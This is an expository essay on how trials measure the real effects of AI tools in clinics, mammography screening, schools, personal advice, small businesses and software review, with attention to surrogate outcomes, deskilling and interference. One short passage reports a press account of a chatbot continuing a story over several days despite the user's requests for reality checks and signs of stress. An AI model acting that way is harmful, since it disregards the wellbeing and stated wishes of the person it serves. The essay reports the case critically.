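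Patients' behaviour can also hide a bad decision. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whom Penda had given inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were less likely to go elsewhere if they felt they had got the medicine they needed. An evaluation that counted visits to other clinics as failures would have scored the inappropriate prescriptions higher.

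Good advice also did not always change what clinicians did. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings for Agweyu and colleagues rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult during the earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. If they learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

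The tool may also have improved the records more than the care. The raters in both studies judged decisions from written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asks about a symptom but doesn't write down the answer, raters can't tell that the clinician asked. The trial results partly fit this explanation, because the notes improved but the measured prescribing did not. For example, correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever was similar in the two groups. But that comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real improvement.

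A tool can be worth having even if it does not reduce treatment failures. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, and running the model cost about $0.04. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up and maintaining the system, and Agweyu and colleagues did not decide to analyse spending until after the trial. The tool may also take up more of clinicians' time. In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, although the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

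### The same plans, judged by different people

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers who read notes reach the same verdict as a doctor who has examined the patient. In their study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which one followed the AI's comments.

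Because the physician's own plan determined the treatment, the AI could not affect any patient's health. The study therefore compares several measures of decision quality and has no patient outcomes.

The health workers reported that the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. But the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference well within the range of chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine less often (about 36% of plans, down from 38%) but included slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

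Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to review the written plans of 59 patients, chosen because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the original and revised plans. The academics found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, but the treating physicians found them only 4 points less often for the same patients. An evaluator who used only the academics' ratings would have reported a clear success.

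It isn't obvious whether the academics or the treating physicians were right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose care the AI's comments often changed. The academics expected larger health benefits from the extra care. They had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the treating physicians had met the patients and may have known which of them were unlikely to benefit. Only long follow-up of patients who received the different plans could settle the question.

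Laboratory tests gave a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the AI's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one test in each group was positive. In about 7% of cases, both before and after the AI's comments, a patient with one of these conditions missed the right treatment or a patient without it was treated for it anyway.

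The AI model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers adopted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they adopted brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. The notes the model received were part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's observations with the physician's, the model's suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

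The Kano results make the improved records at Penda weaker evidence of improved care, but they don't show that only the records improved. The health workers in Kano had different training from Penda's clinical officers, and most of them would normally have referred these patients to a physician. They were also using a prototype, while Penda had spent months refining its tool.

### Mammography: following up an early gain

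Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial measured an early result and then waited for a later one. In the country's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher.

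The first results covered the screening itself. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported on the first 80,033 women. AI support reduced readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. A later preliminary analysis put the increase in detection at 29%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

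Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help the women who have them. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the woman did not need. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If the extra detections included dangerous cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screenings, the interval cancer rate should fall.

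*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The trial tested for non-inferiority, which means showing that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers (a ratio of 1.20). The top of the confidence interval is 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. To show that it reduces interval cancers, the whole interval would have to lie below 1. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

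ecancer nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of 11 or more about 40% of the time.

Non-inferiority was still a useful result because AI support removed nearly half of the reading work. A screening programme short of radiologists has good reason to adopt a method that saves this much labour and is unlikely to miss many more cancers.

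The figures also show how much remains unknown about overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues report sensitivity, the share of all the cancers counted in the trial that screening detected, as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Together with the interval cancers, these percentages give the approximate number of cancers in each group:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
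| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Screening with AI detected about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned to groups of nearly the same size, the true number of cancers in each group should have been similar. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65. Others are probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. The rest may be overdiagnosis.

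Higher sensitivity can't distinguish between these explanations, because detecting an overdiagnosed cancer also raises sensitivity. In the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would, so some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. But about half of the extra cancers detected in this group were invasive.

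Following both groups through later screenings would help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If the double-reading group eventually had as many cancers diagnosed as the AI group, AI would mostly have found cancers earlier. If the gap persisted, overdiagnosis would be more likely. The comparison would be fair only if both groups were screened the same way from then on.

MASAI does not show whether AI-supported screening changes the number of women who die of breast cancer, because deaths are not among the outcomes that Lång and colleagues list for the trial. The interval cancer rate is a surrogate for deaths, and a better one than the detection rate because it counts cancers that screening missed.

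### Predicting a problem and preventing it

A suspicious mammogram leads to a biopsy and, if it confirms cancer, to established treatments. Many prediction systems in schools and public services have no comparable next step. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat such a system as an intervention and measure what changes when an organisation starts to use it. They more often measure how accurately it predicts.

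Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for example, predicts which school students are at risk of not graduating. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perdomo and colleagues that suggested the system had weak or no effects on students' success. That study was observational, so it supports a weaker conclusion than a randomised trial would. However, *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that other early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

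A prediction can be accurate and still point help at the wrong people. Suppose a school can afford to mentor 100 students, and a perfectly calibrated model divides the candidates into two groups:

| | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate without mentoring | 80% | 40% |
| Dropout rate with mentoring | 78% | 30% |
| Dropouts prevented by mentoring 100 students | 2 | 10 |

The school prevents two dropouts if it mentors the highest-risk students and ten if it mentors the medium-risk students. The high-risk students may have problems that mentoring can't solve, such as needing to earn money for their families. The risk score estimates what will happen to a student, but not how much a particular kind of help would change it.

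The benefit also depends on whether the warning changes who gets help. If staff act on a list of F students, the number of extra graduates is roughly:

Extra graduates = F × (a₁ − a₀) × τ

Here a₁ is the share of those students who get help when staff have the warnings, a₀ is the share who would get help without them, and τ is the average increase in the chance of graduating among the students who get help only because of the warning. With 100 students on the list, a₁ at 60%, a₀ at 40% and τ at 10 percentage points, two more students graduate. If teachers already know which students are struggling, a₀ is close to a₁ and even a perfect prediction adds almost nothing. If the school has no effective help to offer, τ is close to zero and a perfect prediction again adds almost nothing.

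Georgia State University combined predictions with people whose job was to act on them. In its programme, MAAPS, dedicated advisers helped students choose courses, drew up degree plans and received alerts when students fell behind. A randomised trial tested the programme at 11 universities with 10,946 students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not been to university, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*. Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* reports that after six years, the graduation rate at Georgia State was seven percentage points higher among students in the programme.

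Across all 11 universities, however, the programme had no significant effect on graduation or on whether students stayed enrolled. The Georgia State result comes from a secondary analysis of one site, and one site out of 11 may show a good result by chance. The result is still worth taking seriously, because Georgia State developed the programme and, according to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, was the only university to run it for all six years.

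An evaluator relying on the first-year results would have reached much the same conclusion as the six-year trial. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)* found no significant effect across the 11 universities after the first year, but at Georgia State the students in the programme had earned 1.2 more credits and had higher grades.

The trial can't show how much the predictions contributed, because it compared the whole package with ordinary advising. Advisers with small caseloads and no alerts might have done as well, and so might alerts from a simple rule, such as a grade average below a fixed level. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to give every student the same access to advisers and send the algorithm's alerts to only some advisers.

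Predicting the effect of help would address the problem in the mentoring example, but staff would still have to use the prediction. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people according to how much each programme was likely to help them. The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers had access to the tool, and those who had it largely ignored its recommendations.

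## How people act on advice, and what repeated use does to them

The caseworkers in that pilot largely ignored the tool's recommendations, but most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice report following it. The effect of the advice depends on which suggestions they choose, how far they follow them and how often they ask again. Repeated use can also change what people are able to do without the tool.

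### The AI Security Institute's advice trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of personal advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies or interests. The eight groups differed in the instructions GPT-4o received and in whether it had personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

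In that survey, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high for a chat about hobbies, but GPT-4o made suggestions in those chats too, and some participants may have said they followed them to please the researchers. The 16-point difference is therefore better evidence of how much personal advice influenced people than the 75.6%. The difference still relies on self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or try to make a good impression.

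Participants were slightly more likely to report following GPT-4o's advice when it had their demographic details and survey answers (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it did not). They did not seem more cautious when more depended on the advice. Over 60% followed it even when automated graders judged that the suggested action was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

GPT-4o rarely gave unsafe advice. The researchers trained a small language model to grade its messages, using clinicians', career coaches' and counsellors' ratings of sample answers. The grader checked every message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any message it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these harmful messages. These figures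 leave out any harmful messages that the grader missed, and the trial measured the effects of filtered advice, which may be safer than an ordinary chatbot's.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores. By the second survey the difference was 0.02, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model) from −0.07 to 0.04. Advice with personal information led to slightly better well-being than advice without it, but not better than a chat about hobbies. In every group, about 6–8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the level that suggests a clinical problem.

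The trial had no group that skipped the conversation altogether, so its result is harder to interpret than it looks. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who had not, by 0.11 in the advice groups and 0.17 in the control group. Suppose that following the advice caused these gains, and that well-being otherwise changed equally in both groups. The expected difference between the groups would then be:

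0.756 × 0.11 − 0.595 × 0.17 ≈ −0.02

This matches the difference in the trial. The result is therefore equally consistent with both kinds of advice helping and with neither helping, since people ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway. Two to three weeks is also too short for most career changes to bring benefits, and a general well-being score may miss a specific benefit, such as better control of an illness.

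### Following advice part of the way

Asking only whether people follow advice also misses how far they follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in a 2024 experiment with 400 employees in South Korea. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. They then saw an AI-generated recommendation and could change their choices, knowing that a bonus depended on how their portfolio performed. A randomly chosen half saw a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a more cautious one that GPT-4o had produced from the same information.

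Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a line from the cautious recommendation (0) to the risky one (1). They then calculated the pass-through, which is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that ended up in people's portfolios:

Pass-through = average position after risky advice − average position after cautious advice

Pass-through was about 0.37, where 1 would mean everyone copied the recommendation and 0 would mean everyone ignored it. Although 81% of people changed their portfolios and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, they covered only about half the distance. This roughly accounts for the pass-through figure, since 0.81 × 0.5 is about 0.4. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

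Some participants wrongly believed their first portfolio was better than the recommended one. They changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of the change was in the direction the AI had recommended. Surveying people only on whether they had changed their minds would not have revealed this difference.

Following only part of a recommendation can limit both the damage from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. Someone who moves their pension only halfway to a riskier portfolio takes on roughly half of the extra risk. But following part of a plan can also be worse than following none of it. If an AI system advises someone to find a new job and then resign, and they only resign, they may end up worse off than if they had ignored the advice. Multiplying a recommendation's value by a single uptake percentage is therefore accurate only if people follow all of it or none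 of it, or if its value rises in proportion to how much they follow.

### The Kenyan business trial

A chatbot often makes several suggestions at once, and the user decides which to try. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affected 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to a GPT-4 business assistant through WhatsApp. The other half received business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners received about 24 on average during the trial. Everyone reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months.

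The assistant had no detectable effect on average, but Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare businesses whose initial performance was above the median with those below it. According to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, and high performers may have done over 15% better. The benefit to high performers is uncertain. In the 2024 version, the estimated effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38. The evidence of harm to low performers is stronger, with an effect of −0.09 and an interval from −0.15 to −0.03.

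High and low performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which group a business belonged to. It did no better than chance, whether it used the owner's questions or the assistant's answers.

The groups did differ in how they described recent changes to their businesses. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 41% of low performers without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and that access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. High performers showed no such increase, and those with the assistant described more specific changes. One found another power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

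To see how choosing among suggestions can produce such a split, let pₖ be the chance that an owner acts on suggestion k, and let vₖ be its effect on profit. If the owner acts on only one suggestion, the expected gain from the whole list is:

Expected gain = Σₖ pₖ vₖ

Suppose the assistant gives two business owners the same three suggestions. Cutting prices would lower profit by 10% because it would not attract enough new customers, advertising would lower it by 5%, and renting out equipment would raise it by 15%. An owner who picked one at random would see no change in profit on average. If one owner cuts prices and the other rents out equipment, the first loses profit and the second gains, but a grader who scored the list would give it the same score in both cases.

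Otis and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why their result differs from those of earlier experiments, in which AI helped the weakest workers most. Those experiments gave people narrow tasks, such as writing or customer support, where the AI's suggestions tended to be either mostly good or mostly bad, so users had less need to judge which ones to follow.

The same suggestion can also help one owner more than another. High performers may have had the money or experience to carry out ideas that would have failed elsewhere. We can't tell from the owners' descriptions whether high performers made better choices or carried them out better. David Holtz, one of the researchers, credits both in a Columbia Business School article.

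The explanation is less certain than the main result because it comes from exploratory analysis, and it has already changed once. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In later versions, they found no meaningful difference in what the groups asked.

The trial also used an early model, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A newer model might ask more about a business before advising its owner, or warn that a discount could lose money. A replication with a current model would show whether these changes would be enough to protect low performers. It could also test the explanation directly by giving some owners the full list of suggestions and others only the one an experienced adviser considered best for their business.

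### Five days of relationship advice

People may also follow advice more readily as they get used to an AI system. In the AI Security Institute's trial, experienced chatbot users were more likely to say that they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but they may have used chatbots more because they already trusted them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed the same people over time. Participants talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and 992 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

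Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the memory group, the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in before the study. In the control group, it had no personal information.

Participants in all three groups became more willing to act on the model's advice as the days went by. They also felt closer to the model and rated it more competent and useful, but they did not find its responses more appropriate. The increases were small, and most did not depend on personalisation. Becoming more willing to follow advice is reasonable if the advice has proved good, but the study did not measure how the advice turned out, so it can't show whether participants' growing confidence was justified.

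After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the advice than people in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know personal details may feel intrusive at first. This could explain the result in the survey group but not in the memory group, whose model had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. Akbulut and colleagues also note that the personalised models had different instructions, which may explain the gap. The gap narrowed over the five days, most clearly in the survey group.

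This result seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's trial, in which personal information slightly increased uptake. But Akbulut and colleagues asked people right after each conversation how willing they were to act on the advice, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what they had done. People can feel uneasy about advice and still follow it, especially if it fits their situation.

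After five days, people in the control and memory groups also felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before the study. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends or experts did not fall. The drop in the other two groups could be an early sign of dependence on AI, but five days is too short to know whether it lasts. The study also had no group that didn't use AI, so some of the changes may have come from the daily topics or from answering the same questions repeatedly.

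### Performance with the tool and ability without it

Depending on an AI system mainly harms people when they have to do the task themselves or need to notice the system's mistakes. A tool can improve people's performance while they use it and still leave them less able to manage without it, so evaluators need to measure how people perform both with and without the tool.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, students practised on problems and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version, which had information from teachers about each problem and gave hints instead of full answers. A control group practised with only textbooks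 and notes.

| Compared with textbooks and notes | Practice with the tool | Exam without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have looked like a great success. The exam showed that students who used the ordinary chatbot had learned less, probably because many of them asked for answers instead of working them out. The tutor version avoided this harm, but students did not learn measurably more from it than from their textbooks. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

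The trial took place at one school, and each exam came right after the practice session, so the trial does not show how long the difference lasted. Because the students were learning new material, the results show that a chatbot can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but not that it takes away a skill they already have.

How much a loss of skill matters depends partly on how often people have to work without the tool. Suppose an employee scores 60 on a task alone and 80 with an AI system, but after a year of relying on it would score only 50 alone. If the system is available for a share q of the work, the employee's average score is:

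80q + 50(1 − q)

The average is above 60 whenever the system is available more than a third of the time. But the average weights all tasks equally, and the system could fail when a mistake would do the most harm. The score of 80 may also fall over time if the employee becomes worse at spotting the system's errors. In the Kenyan trial, the owners who seemed to gain from the assistant were those best able to tell which suggestions suited their businesses. If long use of an AI system weakens that kind of judgement, people will get less from its advice.

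### Did doctors lose skill after using AI?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer).

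After the centres introduced AI, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Patients examined after AI arrived may have had fewer adenomas. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. The centres also got busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and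 doctors with more patients may have been more tired or hurried.

Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they achieved before they had the tool. Their skill may have fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it. It is at least as likely that a change in the patients or the workload lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI.

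Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they expected the AI to point out polyps. Patients would be harmed either way, but lost attention might return much faster than lost skill. To find out whether AI caused the drop, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without it for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result justifies monitoring doctors' unaided performance but doesn't establish how much skill they lose.

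### Harms that build up over many conversations

*Position* argues that tests of a single conversation miss gradual harms such as over-reliance. In one press account it cites, a user became absorbed in a chatbot's story over several days, losing sleep and neglecting meals. The user asked for reality checks and mentioned growing stress, but the chatbot continued the story. A grader who saw only one of the chatbot's encouraging replies might have found nothing wrong with it.

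The argument is sound as a matter of logic. If a harm appears only after 20 conversations, a test with one conversation per person can't detect it, however many people take part. Rare problems also become more common with repeated use. In the AI Security Institute's trial, 22 of 2,302 people would have seen a potentially harmful message in one unfiltered conversation. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, the share of people who would see at least one such message over 50 conversations is:

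1 − (1 − 22/2,302)⁵⁰ ≈ 38%

The true share would be lower if the risk were concentrated among a few vulnerable people, but those people would then see such messages more often.

The evidence that such harms are common is much weaker. *Position* reports no new data, and the AI Security Institute's trial, which it cites, could not test for gradual harm because each participant had only one conversation. Akbulut and colleagues found changes over five days that would not have shown up in a single session, but some may be harmless or helpful.

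The mathematics trial shows that some harms don't take months to detect if researchers test people without the tool. Problems such as isolation and growing dependence still require longer studies. None of the studies discussed here followed people through months of ordinary chatbot use, so they can't show how many users have these problems.

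## Effects on other people and on shared resources

Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. It is unlikely when a student practises mathematics alone, but much more likely when people compete for something limited, such as customers, road space or a colleague's time. In the Kenyan business trial, for example, an owner who won customers by following the assistant's advice may have taken them from a competitor, in which case the town as a whole gained less than the owner did.

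### When everyone takes the same advice

In an invented example, 1,000 drivers commute on road A, which always takes 20 minutes. Road B is empty at first, and takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it. A navigation app sends 100 drivers to road B. They arrive in 12 minutes, so each saves 8. If the app sends all 1,000, road B takes 30 minutes and each driver loses 10.

| Drivers sent to road B | Minutes on road B | Minutes saved per driver sent | Minutes saved in total |
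|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 800 |
| 250 | 15 | 5 | 1,250 |
| 500 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 30 | −10 | −10,000 |

A developer who tested the app on 100 drivers would correctly find that it saved them 8 minutes each, but would be wrong to expect the same saving after giving everyone the advice. Testing the app on half the drivers wouldn't reveal the harm either, because both roads would then take 20 minutes and the app would seem to make no difference.

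Judging each recommendation separately has the same weakness. When 400 drivers are on road B, sending one more there saves that driver about 2 minutes but delays each of the others by 1/50 of a minute, a total of 8 minutes. The recommendation helps the driver who gets it but increases the group's total travel time. An app that kept sending drivers to road B as long as each new one saved time would stop at about 500, although the total saving peaks at 250.

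Some of the people who lose may not use the app. Suppose 300 local drivers already take road B, and the trip takes 16 minutes. If the app sends 100 more drivers there, the trip takes 18 minutes. The app's users save 200 minutes in total, but the local drivers lose 600. A trial that recruited only app users would show a benefit, for the same reason that a trial of antibiotics can miss the harm that antibiotic resistance does to other patients.

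### Randomising cities or days

To measure what happens when everyone gets the advice, researchers can use cluster randomisation, which randomises whole groups that don't affect one another. Suppose 20 cities each have the same two roads and 1,000 drivers. In ten cities the app sends everyone to road B, and in the other ten everyone stays on road A. The average journey takes 30 minutes in the first ten cities and 20 in the others, so the trial measures the 10 minutes that the advice adds.

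The cost is precision. Drivers in the same city share the same weather and roadworks, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 drivers from different places. The number of people needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With 1,000 drivers per city and ρ at 0.05, the design effect is about 51, so the 20,000 drivers provide as much information as roughly 390 independent ones. (The later Penda trial, which randomised clinicians, allowed for an increase of only half, partly because each clinician saw far fewer than 1,000 patients.)

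If journey times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the 95% confidence interval from the 20 cities would be about ±2.1 minutes. Randomising the same 20,000 drivers individually would narrow it to about ±0.3 minutes. But if half the drivers in each city took road B, the individual trial would give an estimated effect of zero, and its narrow interval would exclude the true loss of 10 minutes. The city trial would easily detect that loss but would probably miss an effect of one minute. Adding drivers in the same 20 cities would barely help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between cities.

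Researchers with only one city can randomise time periods instead. On randomly chosen days, the app sends everyone to road B, and on the other days everyone takes road A. Permanent differences between cities don't affect the result, because the city is compared with itself. If the days are independent, with 20 days of each kind and a standard deviation of 3 minutes between daily averages, the interval would extend about 1.9 minutes on either side of the estimate.

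This design requires the effect of one period to end before the next begins. If 300 drivers kept using road B out of habit on the days without advice, the average journey on those days would fall to 18.8 minutes, and the measured loss would be 11.2 minutes instead of 10. Longer periods reduce this carry-over, but they leave fewer periods to compare. Switching the advice on and off also can't measure effects that take months to build up, such as a loss of skill. Trials that compare cities have a similar carry-over problem if many drivers commute between them.

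Both designs compare giving the advice to everyone with giving it to no one. With enough cities, researchers can also vary the share of drivers who get the advice, for example 10% in some cities, 25% in others and 100% in the rest. In the road example, this would show that the advice is worth giving to only about a quarter of the drivers.

### Reviewers' attention in software work

Attention is a shared resource that can be overloaded. Software developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to the product. A developer who uses AI to produce twice as many pull requests also asks for twice as many reviews.

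*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

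The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still did more reviewing in total. If the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same months, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

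The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it recorded the extra output but not the change in reviewing. It is less clear whether that change did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, which are the delayed effects that careful review is supposed to prevent. The study also did not measure how tired reviewers were or what they missed.

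The company did not randomise which developers used AI or when they started. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its previous level by April 2026. This comparison may suffer from interference, because all the developers depend on the same reviewers. If colleagues had to spend more time reviewing AI-written code and wrote less of their own, the comparison would overstate the gain to the company. A trial could avoid this by randomising teams that don't review one another's work.

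The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending on AI tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a wider group of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) by only 30%.

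Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with equal weights, where X is the code produced and H is the human effort on the next stage, output is:

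Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also put more effort into the next stage.

The pattern fits a shortage of reviewers, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure reviewers' workload. Releases might grow more slowly than commits for other reasons, such as developers putting more changes into each release or using AI for experiments they never intended to publish. The study also relies mainly on public projects, so it provides little evidence about software that companies build for their own use.

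More releases don't necessarily help users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This could mean the additional apps were poor, or that users had trouble finding them. Users' attention is also limited, so a successful app may draw some of its users from other apps.

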